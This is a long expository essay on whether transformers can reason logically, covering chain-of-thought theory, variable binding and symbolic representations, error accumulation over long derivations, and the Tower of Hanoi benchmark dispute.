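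But no single power of $n$ steps is enough for every problem in P. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that whenever the number of steps is at least $n$, raising it to a slightly higher power lets transformers solve strictly more problems. For example, some problems need more than $n^2$ steps but no more than $n^{2.1}$. Unlike the limit on a single pass, this result does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

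Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use logarithmic precision and idealised attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest. They also let a layer normalise a selected part of a vector, which slightly generalises what standard transformers do. The idealised attention is probably not essential, because Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 result that softmax attention with logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as needed.

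The written tokens also have to record the results of the steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) treats blank filler tokens as a restricted chain of thought. Filler tokens add no serial steps, so even with a polynomial number of them, the network stays within TC0.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A *Turing machine* is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table that determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A transformer has no tape and cannot change a token once it is written, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction each token it writes records one machine step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move.

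Suppose the head starts at cell 0. It writes *a* and moves right, writes *b* and moves right, then writes *c* and moves left. To carry out the fourth step, the transformer:

1. adds up the moves so far, which gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the head is at cell 1;
2. finds the most recent step at which the head was at cell 1, which is the second;
3. reads the symbol from that step's record, *b*;
4. looks up *b* and the current state in the machine's table, and writes the next record.

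Attention does the first three, matching cell numbers by direction as it did log entries. A small network stores the table. If the machine's head has never visited the cell, the cell still holds its original input symbol or a blank. Each machine step takes one token, and the same weights work for inputs of any length.

Some Turing machines can run any program they receive as input, so one fixed set of weights could in principle run any program, including one that applies rules of inference. The argument's third premise, that written reasoning does not compensate for what a transformer lacks, is therefore false as a claim about expressivity, at least for problems in P. It could still be true of what transformers learn, or of how well they perform within a practical number of steps.

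### How many steps are necessary

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum lengths for chains of thought in transformers whose attention heads each read only the position with the highest score. For parity, the number of written steps must grow in proportion to the length $N$ of the string, so writing the running parity after each bit is optimal up to a constant factor.

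The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so as to draw the attention heads away from the rest. Every value in the network then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, so each written token can be determined by fixing a few more. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this fixes the whole chain and the answer while most of the bits are still free. But the correct answer for parity depends on every free bit, because flipping any one of them changes it.

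The same method shows that multiplying two $N$-digit numbers needs at least about $N$ steps. The school method takes about $N^2$ steps, but the researchers give a chain based on the Fourier transform that takes about $N \log N$. A problem that a finite-state machine can solve either needs no chain at all or, like the swap log, needs one that grows in proportion to the input.

These bounds are worst-case and apply only to this restricted attention. As explained earlier, a transformer with ordinary attention and suitable weights can compute parity without a chain. In training, however, transformers behave more like the restricted model. Amiri and colleagues trained them on parity with strings of up to 500 bits, supplying only every $k$-th step of the chain, and the networks succeeded only up to about $k = 3$. Filler dots helped much less than real steps, even when dots far outnumbered bits.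 The likely reason is that computing a function as sensitive as parity requires weights within a very narrow range, which training rarely finds for long inputs.

Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some more realistic kind of transformer could learn much shorter chains for these problems. They suggest that if none can, tools or changes to the architecture may be unavoidable, because successful chains would be too long to be practical. Faster hardware could weaken that argument, since it depends on how much computation is practical.

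### Problems that stay hard for every method

Some logical problems are probably outside P. An argument built from 50 true-or-false statements has about $10^{15}$ combinations of truth values to check for a counterexample, and if P ≠ NP, no method can decide all such arguments in polynomial time. In the worst case, a transformer would then need chains longer than any polynomial, and a symbolic solver's running time would also grow faster than any polynomial. For arguments that use "for any x" and similar phrases, no program can always decide validity. Worst-case hardness is therefore no reason to prefer symbolic solvers, though good ones handle many large practical problems and may take each step faster and more exactly than a language model.

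### Whether training finds these methods

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their constructions do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps. Training covers only some lengths, so a network that has learned the general method should also solve problems longer than any it saw in training, an ability called *length generalization*.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, prove that a one-layer transformer with no information about positions can learn to solve problems by writing out the steps. Each problem gives a starting value and a list of clauses such as $x_2 = g_2(x_1)$, where the action $g_2$ turns the value of $x_1$ into the value of $x_2$. The network writes out the values one by one. It first learns to apply one action, and then learns from two-step problems to attend to the clause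 and the value that the next step needs. During training it always receives the correct earlier steps.

How far the result generalizes depends on the actions. If they are additions modulo 6, only one action leads from a given value to another, so training reinforces attention only to the right clause. The network's attention becomes focused enough for problems far longer than two steps. If the actions are rearrangements of five objects, 24 of the 120 take an object from one given place to another. About one in five irrelevant clauses therefore leads to the right value by chance, and training doesn't penalize attention to them. The attention stays loosely focused, and a longer problem has more irrelevant clauses to dilute it. In that case, the proof guarantees success only up to twice the training length.

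The remedy is to let the network solve problems twice as long as those it was trained on, train it on its own answers, and repeat. Networks trained on addition modulo 6 with problems of length 5 were almost perfect at length 160, even though they had to write every step themselves. On the task with five objects, they needed three rounds of self-training, at lengths 10, 20 and 40, to do about as well.

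So a transformer can learn to solve a problem that is probably beyond any single pass, without an added memory or logical unit. But the researchers chose the form of the chain and the order of training, and for the proof they fixed most of the attention weights at zero. The result doesn't establish that a language model trained on ordinary text learns such a method. It does suggest one cause of failure. The network finds clauses by variable name, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the position information in most transformers interferes with this on longer problems.

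### One long chain or many short ones

Software can use the same number of tokens for one long chain or for many short chains followed by a vote. Mirtaheri and colleagues, whose theorem about voting over very short chains came up earlier, also studied longer chains on the same problem of deciding which of two points is connected to a starting point. In one version, the graph is two separate paths, and the researchers assume that each step of a chain looks up the neighbours of one point. Under that assumption, a chain that makes fewer look-ups than about half the number of links in a path is right exactly half the time, so voting doesn't help.

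Another version has a series of junctions, each connected to the next by a short route and a long route. Here, a chain somewhat longer than the shortest path may still do hardly better than chance. The number of such chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions, but a single chain about a third longer usually succeeds. The assumption about look-ups is plausible, but nobody has proved that transformers must work that way.

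The experiments fit the theory. With five levels of junctions and some dead ends, a four-layer transformer trained on full searches, including wrong turns, found a valid route every time, while one trained only on shortest paths never did. Shortest paths make the cleanest proofs, but they contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. Reinforcement learning partly made up for this. On an easier version of the task, a network trained on direct routes raised its success rate from 21% to 92% after four rounds of further training on its own successful attempts, and its chains became longer.

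### Cost, mistakes and what the chain reveals

Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a long chain roughly quadruples the work of attention, and the system has to keep data about every token in memory. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes will often be impractical. Given a manual of 200 rules in the worst possible order, a model that checks every rule in turn, and starts again whenever it has learned something new, could write 40,000 lines. At ten tokens a line, that is 400,000 tokens, too many for a 256,000-token window. A model that always picked a useful rule next would need at most 200 lines, so the length of the chain depends heavily on how well the model has learned in training to choose rules.

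The theorems also assume that every step is correct. Trained models make occasional mistakes, and in the swap log a single wrong arrangement usually makes all the later ones wrong unless the model corrects it.

Finally, a model may write a chain of steps that could produce the answer but reach the answer another way. Li and colleagues cite findings that worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers even when the steps in them are wrong. If one pass can solve a problem, a model can write a faulty chain and still answer correctly. If TC0 and NC1 differ, one pass cannot solve every long swap log, so the written tokens have to carry part of the computation. Even then, their role in the computation may differ from what they appear to mean to a reader.

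## Whether neural networks can bind variables and apply rules to new cases

A chain of thought gives a transformer more steps, but each step still has to apply a rule to the right objects. The plant manual's rule about failing pumps should work even for a pump that arrived yesterday. Long before transformers existed, critics doubted that neural networks could learn such rules. Their argument is an important source of the claim that logic needs variables built into the network.

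### The argument from systematicity

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argues against *connectionism*, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units whose connections change with learning. The paper contrasts knowing a native language with memorizing a phrase book, where a person can learn any one phrase without the others. A native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this *systematicity* and argue that thought has it too.

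Their explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently. A network could instead have one feature for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved". If neither feature has parts, the two have no more in common with each other than with a feature for "has a handle", so a network could easily have one without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, much as a computer chip does. McLaughlin, in *Systematicity redux*, describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. Either their theory fails to explain systematicity, or it explains it by implementing symbols and so offers no alternative to a symbolic theory. The second outcome defeats connectionism as a rival theory of the mind, but it would help someone who only wants reliable deduction, because a network that learned to implement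 symbols might need no architectural support.

### Rules that apply to any value

Marcus adds an argument about learning in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He distinguishes a table of memorized cases from an operation on a variable, such as $f(x) = x$, which works for any $x$. People who see the inputs 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each with an identical output, usually guess that the output for 1111 is 1111. Marcus trained a small network to copy inputs that ended in 0, and for 1111 it generally output 1110.

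The cause is the training algorithm, *back-propagation*, which changes the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in proportion to

$$x_i\,\delta_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of the sending unit and $\delta_j$ is an error signal at the receiving unit. If the last input digit is always 0, then $x_i$ is always 0 and the weights from that unit never change. Meanwhile the last output unit learns to produce 0, and what the other output units learn about copying doesn't carry over to it. Experience with the digit in a different task doesn't help either. Marcus trained another network to invert all 16 four-digit inputs but to copy only those ending in 0, and it still could not copy 1111.

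Marcus acknowledges that 1110 fits the training data, but people generalize differently, and they seem to do so from a very early age. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues played infants two minutes of three-word "sentences" that followed either an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern. The test sentences used only new words, and 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the ones that broke the pattern they had heard.

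Marcus doesn't conclude that networks cannot represent rules. Some settings of the weights copy every digit, but others fit the same examples without doing so, and back-propagation does not favour the ones that copy. In the terms used earlier, this is an argument about learnability rather than expressivity. Applied to logic, the two arguments together run roughly as follows:

1. Reliable reasoning is systematic, so a reasoner that can apply a rule to some objects can apply it to others, in any of the rule's roles.
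2. That takes representations with reusable parts, and rules that operate on variables.
3. The design of an ordinary network guarantees neither, and training teaches it only the kinds of cases that the data contain.
4. So someone has to build the missing structure in.

### How a vector can hold a structure

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a method for encoding symbolic structures as vectors, called a *tensor product representation*. It treats a structure as a set of *roles*, each with a *filler*. Suppose the plant manual has the rule "for any x and y, if pump x can back up pump y, then y can back up x". In the statement "A backs up B", A fills the backup pump role and B the main pump role.

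Simply adding a vector for A to a vector for B gives the same result for "A backs up B" and "B backs up A". Smolensky's method instead *binds* each filler to its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let A be (1, 2), B be (3, 1), the backup role (1, 1) and the main role (1, −1). Binding gives a small grid of numbers for each pump, and the sum of the grids represents the whole statement:

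$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{A as backup}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{B as main}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

"B backs up A" gives a different grid, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1). In the first grid, the average of the two columns is (1, 2), the vector for A, so A is the backup pump. Half the difference between the columns is (3, 1), the vector for B, so B is the main pump. Zhang and McCoy (2026) state in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that fillers can always be recovered exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a combination of the others.

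In this example, changing the signs in the second column applies the manual's rule, turning "A backs up B" into "B backs up A". The same operation works for any two pumps, including one whose vector has never appeared before, so the rule doesn't require a list of cases.

This shows that vectors can have the reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but not that a network would come to use them, since I chose the role vectors and the sign change in the example by hand. Marcus accepts tensor products as a way to attach values to variables, but points out that applying rules to those values, or learning the rules, requires further machinery.

 

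*On being systematically connectionist* (1994), a review of the debate, concluded that it was generally unclear whether models such as Smolensky's had met the challenge. More recent experiments test whether trained networks develop similar internal structure on their own.

### Abstract roles in a trained language model

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the infants' two patterns. Each prompt contained two complete examples of one pattern and a third without its last token, all made of random tokens. The model supplied the missing token correctly 95% of the time. Because the tokens were random, it could not have found the answer through ordinary associations between words.

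The researchers traced this ability to three groups of *attention heads*, the separate attention computations that run side by side within a layer:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last token of each example with the two before it, and encode mainly whether it plays role A or role B.
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use those roles to predict which role comes next.
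- In later layers, *retrieval heads* look up the token that fills this role in the unfinished example.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same token plays different roles. The last "cup" plays role A in "cup hat cup" but role B in "hat cup cup". Copying the outputs of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other shifted the model's prediction towards the other pattern's answer. Switching off the most influential heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least influential heads in the same layers had the same effect only when nearly all of them were off.

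The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs also carry some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be one reason language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the same. Their copying experiment used only prompts the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism failed or played no part in the other 5%.

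### What leads a network to learn roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch so they could vary the data and the architecture. Each problem had one complete example followed by two more tokens. The right answer after "13 49 49, 7 22" is 22, because the example follows the pattern ABB, while the right answer after "13 49 13, 7 22" is 7, because the example follows ABA.

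A network might solve such problems without representing the pattern in any general form, so Li and Webb tested for one by intervening on the network's vectors:

1. They ran 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts, built from the same tokens, and recorded the vectors at the third token.
2. They averaged the vectors for each pattern. Since the tokens were the same, the difference between the averages should reflect only the pattern.
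3. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the vector at the third token and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. In a new ABB prompt, they did the reverse.
4. They checked whether the network now gave the answer that the other pattern would require.

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts on which it did. The tokens in the prompt stay the same throughout, so a high flip rate means that the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens and uses that representation to choose its answer. Li and Webb generally measured it when a network first reached 95% accuracy:

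| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| 50 tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 500 or more tokens, 2 rules | Close to 100% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| No tokens tied to one role | 98% |
| All tokens tied to one role | Near 0% |

With 200 examples, the networks learned their training problems but failed on new ones. With 100 tokens and two rules, they also solved new problems, but apparently by a statistical method that did not represent the pattern abstractly. Their flip rate rose sharply when training continued long after they had become accurate.

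With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate, compared with 0% for the standard 12-layer one. Li and Webb's explanation is that the small network lacked the capacity to learn the statistical shortcut. If so, a larger network can sometimes take longer to learn the more general method.

The last two rows of the table concern another kind of shortcut. When half the vocabulary appears only as A and the other half only as B, a network can identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. It scores almost perfectly on problems with the same regularity, much as BERT did on deduction problems from a familiar source.

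Li and Webb then swapped the two halves of the vocabulary, so that every token filled a role it had never filled in training. Networks trained on 100 tokens that were all tied to a role failed this test, but those trained on 10,000 tokens passed it, no matter how many of the tokens were tied. This is direct evidence against the third premise, because passing required the networks to go beyond the token–role combinations in their training data. Marcus's network had failed a similar test, in which it had to copy a digit it had previously only inverted.

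### Whether the architecture matters

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might have helped it handle symbols. One version used different weights at each position in the small networks that follow attention. Another used the same matrix to compute queries, keys and values. Both reached a flip rate of 100%. A third version replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with a small learned network and averaged about 90%.

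Li and Webb then tested a network without attention, a *multilayer perceptron*, which receives all the tokens at once and passes them through successive layers. It reached 100% accuracy in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. When they tied more tokens to a role, the perceptron's flip rate fell, as the transformer's had.

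The same held for a second task, which is closer to variable binding in logic. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to output "tall", so it must track which description belongs to which name. Both kinds of network reached a flip rate of 100%. Tying every token to one role reduced the transformer's rate to 44%.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that binding needs a special architecture, but they don't show that architecture is irrelevant. Even the plain network used one learned vector for each token, whatever its position, and used the same vectors to produce its output. It could copy any token by passing its vector through, whereas Marcus's network had to learn to copy each digit separately. The plain network also has a fixed number of input positions, so it can't read a longer list of rules.

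The tasks are also tiny, with two roles and one step of inference. A deduction from a plant manual may involve dozens of objects, and each new step can assign different objects to the same variables. Even the small transformers reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found in Llama. These transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the pattern in a different way, without the other two groups of heads.

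### Replacing a model's representations with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested more varied tasks. Smolensky is one of the researchers, and their hypothesis is that ordinary networks learn tensor products without anyone designing them to. They fitted the equation

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

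to a network's internal vectors. Here $f_i \otimes r_i$ is a filler bound to its role, as in the pump example, while $W$ and $b$ convert the sum into the network's own coordinates. The researchers then replaced the network's vectors with the ones from the equation and let it continue. If the equation had missed something important, the answers should have got worse.

Their most detailed test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of transforming English sentences. In every layer, they replaced the vectors for the variable part of each problem. The largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. The equation did worse when they gave all the words the same role, which suggests that the roles carry information the model needs.

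They could also edit a single part. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it back as a description of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

Another test by McCoy and colleagues bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry about features without parts. They fitted the equation without certain combinations of filler and role, then checked whether it could predict the model's vectors for those combinations. If the model stored each combination as a separate feature, the equation would have no basis for these predictions. On every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, the predictions were much better than they would be in that case.

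However, only the equation was missing those combinations, which may well have been in the model's training data. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which networks often failed at *systematic generalization*, the correct use of known parts in new combinations. In one from 2020, networks whose training data had "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

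The researchers also supplied the roles themselves, using rules written for each task. The equation therefore shows how GPT-OSS stores the structure of a problem, but not how it works out that structure or uses it afterwards. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, and the equation closely reproduced that performance, so a model can apparently store premises in a symbolic form and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

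The stored structure is also imprecise. In another experiment, a separate network learned to reconstruct complex sentences from the vectors that language models produce at the final full stop. It got 71% of sentences exactly right from the vectors in one of GPT-OSS's middle layers, and 96% from the equation's cleaner version of those vectors. This is probably the best evidence here for building binding into the architecture, as *Attention as Binding* proposes, since more exact binding might prevent some errors. But the experiment measured recall of a sentence rather than deduction, and nobody has used this approach to show that a model with exact binding would reason better.

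These findings arguably support Fodor and Pylyshyn in part, because networks that handle structure well seem to contain something like symbols. McCoy and colleagues take a middle position, that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. On either view, training can produce the symbol-like structure, so the argument does not show that someone has to build it in. The remaining case for added structure concerns reliability and depends on how often a model that has learned to bind variables fails to bind them correctly.

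## How errors build up in long derivations, and how valid the steps are

A long derivation gives a model many chances to go wrong. Suppose a model binds its variables and applies its rules correctly in 99.9% of steps. If its errors are independent of one another, the probability that 1,000 steps in a row are all correct is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If each step of a derivation independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $L$ steps succeed with probability $p^L$. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* to explain why models fail at long puzzles. Under the formula, a model has to cut its error rate per step by about half to succeed as often on derivations twice as long.

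If the model also catches and repairs 99% of its errors, only one step in 100,000 stays wrong. The share of 1,000-step derivations that succeed then rises from 37% to $0.99999^{1000}$, or about 99%, even though the steps are no more accurate at the first attempt.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The 37% figure depends on errors being spread evenly. If errors instead came in bursts of ten, with one burst in every tenth derivation, the average would still be one error per 1,000 steps, but 90% of the derivations would contain no errors.

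The formula also assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. That is roughly true for the log of pump swaps but less accurate for deduction from a rulebook. There, a model that overlooks a conclusion can still draw it later, and a false conclusion changes the answer only if a later step uses it, though it makes the derivation invalid either way.

The more hopeful figure of 99% holds only if the model recognises nearly all of its errors, including those that come from a misunderstanding it still has when it checks. It also has to leave correct steps alone. If it turned one correct step in 1,000 into a wrong one while checking, the success rate would fall back to about 36%.

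### Smooth functions and sharp rules

Another argument for unavoidable errors is that a network's output changes continuously with its input vectors, whereas the output of a logical rule changes abruptly. A continuous function that has to be 0 on one side of a boundary and 1 on the other must pass through ½ in between, so it is badly wrong near the boundary. If its slope is never steeper than $K$, the transition has a width of at least $1/K$. More training can reduce the average error, but the worst-case error stays at ½ or more. Yuan and colleagues recommend training objectives that sharpen the boundaries between cases, which is one response to this problem.

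The argument holds only if some inputs fall in the transition zone, and logical inputs usually don't. For example, the function $x + y - 2xy$ is smooth, yet it gives exactly the right answer to "is exactly one of X and Y true?" for all four combinations of 0 and 1. It takes intermediate values only at points such as $x = 0.5$, which don't correspond to any input.

Small inaccuracies don't have to carry over from one step to the next. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and the software picks the most probable token, the next step starts from an exact symbol. Digital circuits rely on the same effect. Their voltages vary continuously, but each gate restores them to a clear 0 or 1.

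The argument would hold for a problem in which the inputs a network must tell apart get closer together as the problem grows. Parity is such a problem for a network that averages over its whole input. Flipping one bit out of 500 changes the average by only 0.2%, so the network needs an ever steeper slope as strings get longer. This is consistent with the trouble Amiri and colleagues had training transformers on parity. But if the network writes down the running parity after each bit, every step involves just two bits and the difficulty disappears. The approximation argument therefore supports taking small written steps, but it doesn't show that small steps must contain errors.

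Random sampling is a separate source of error. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so sampling in proportion to those probabilities will occasionally pick a wrong token even when the right one is much more probable. Always picking the most probable token removes this risk, but doesn't help when that token is wrong.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which became the best-known test of long reasoning. It gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and raised the difficulty of each in small steps. The main models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had a budget of 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move.

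The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks, this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. A simple method is to alternate between two kinds of move. The solver first moves the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction, returning to the first peg after the last, and then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Each move is easy to find, so the puzzle mainly tests exact execution over a long sequence.

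In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with eight and failed with nine. As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Performance did not improve when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The researchers concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

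A sudden collapse is less telling than it looks, because the formula $p^L$ predicts one even if a model is equally reliable on every move:

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99.5% of moves are right | Success if 99.95% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 13% |

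The number of moves doubles with every disk, so making each move ten times more reliable gains only about three disks.

However, the formula doesn't fit the details of the results. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point in any long solution. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong within the first 50 with twelve. The larger puzzle made each move less reliable, which is harder to explain by random slips adding up.

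### Objections and the reply

Lawsen (2025) argued that the failures came mostly from the experiment's design. The comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, is dated June 10 and is partly tongue-in-cheek. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that long solutions run into output limits. In an independent replication, a model stopped partway through a solution, writing that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A simulator counts such an answer as a failure.

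A second problem affected the river-crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents share a boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and gave models a score of zero on them.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens each.

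Lawsen later revised the comment and withdrew an important calculation. The original version assumed that models write the full list of moves again at every step, which would fill 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. Others pointed out that models write the list only once. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 disks. In the revision, Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before that limit, and suggested that they stopped early because they wrongly estimated how much they could write. Lawsen also acknowledged that there were too few trials with programs to support firm statistics.

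Shojaee and colleagues answered in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They removed the Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 disks and the river-crossing results for six or more pairs. On output limits, they pointed out that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes at around move 40 of 255. This is a good reply, because an illegal move at that point is an error and not just a shortened answer. On the river crossings, they noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable and takes 11 crossings.

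Random sampling can't be the main cause of these errors, because DeepSeek-R1 did worse when it always picked the most probable token. It failed at eight disks instead of nine in the Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks instead of 30 in a block-stacking puzzle. The moves it assigned the highest probability were often wrong.

The objection about programs is partly a disagreement about what to measure. The short program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook example, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, not that it can carry the method out. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test whether models can carry it out, and they compare tool use to a student answering an integration exam with software. But someone who needs the moves can run the program, so the same result can count against the network alone and in favour of a system that includes the network and can run its programs.

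### Retests with smaller steps

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would do better at the Tower of Hanoi if asked for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next prompt continued from there. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, which suggests that long outputs were not the problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks and often moved the disks back and forth legally without making progress.

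Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, used a program that displayed the position after every move and blocked illegal moves, so the models no longer had to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning, failed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They also got caught in loops. With eight disks, in about 40% of returns to an earlier position, they repeated a continuation they had already tried. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

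These results are evidence against output limits as the explanation, but stepwise prompts may also make the puzzle harder in one respect. A model that writes the whole solution can follow a memorized pattern from the beginning. If it starts from the middle, it has to calculate the best move from the current position, which is enough to determine it.

The results for the river-crossing puzzle were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, with ten attempts at each. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with the cases that used a boat for two. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

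The case with 100 pairs is long but repetitive. One pair can stay with the boat and take another pair across on each trip, so everyone is always with their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few sequences work, and the solver has to find one. So for this model, having to search for a solution mattered more than the number of steps. The formula $p^L$ leaves this out because it treats all steps as equally hard.

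### Chains of equalities

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) uses a task with only one kind of inference. The model receives a list of equalities between variables, such as $a_3 = a_8$ and $a_8 = a_{21}$, and has to determine whether two given variables are equal. This is equivalent to determining whether two points in a graph are connected, the problem Mirtaheri and colleagues studied theoretically.

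The researchers generated each list at random by including every possible equality with the same probability, and then varied that probability. With very few equalities, most variables are unconnected. With very many, most pairs are linked by a short chain. The longest chains occur in between. The highest error rates at any density, with 144 variables, were:

| Model | Writes a chain of thought | Highest error rate |
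|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | About 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Yes | About 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | About 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | About 1% |

With 89 variables, the contrast between R1 and V3.2 without a chain was similar, at under 3.5% against over 85%.

The questions have yes-or-no answers, so an error rate of 90% is much worse than guessing. Without a chain of thought, V3.2 probably tended to answer no unless it found the equality in the list. It was wrong 4.4% of the time when the list stated the equality directly, 58% when the answer needed two links, and about 85% when it needed three. The right answer in all these cases is yes.

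V3.2 appears twice in the table, once with written reasoning before the answer and once without. It scored over 90% with written reasoning and about 1% without it, and the difference is not due to a new layer or memory. On problems of this size, written reasoning made up for most of what a single pass lacks, which is evidence against the third premise of the argument for architectural support.

R1's remaining errors did become more common as chains grew longer, rising from about 0.04% for three links to 0.78% for seven. This increase is too steep to be explained by errors accumulating from step to step, which is how Zheng and colleagues interpret it. If errors this rare were independent, seven links would produce only a little over twice as many as three, but R1 made about 20 times as many. A likelier cause is that long chains occur in lists with many dead ends, so the model has to search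 more to find them.

With 200 variables, R1's error rate rose above 10% at some densities, even when each conversation contained a single question. Each of these rates comes from 100 questions, and the highest of many such rates will be partly due to luck. Still, R1 clearly lacked a method that works equally well at every size. Without a chain of thought, V3.2 made fewer errors when the same problem was worded in terms of connected points in a graph.

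### Nine puzzles of growing difficulty

In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported a broader test with nine puzzles at up to six levels of difficulty. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi, river crossings, Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and *Boolean satisfiability*, which involves finding truth values that make a logical formula true. A program checked each answer against the rules, and one illegal move or broken constraint made the whole answer wrong.

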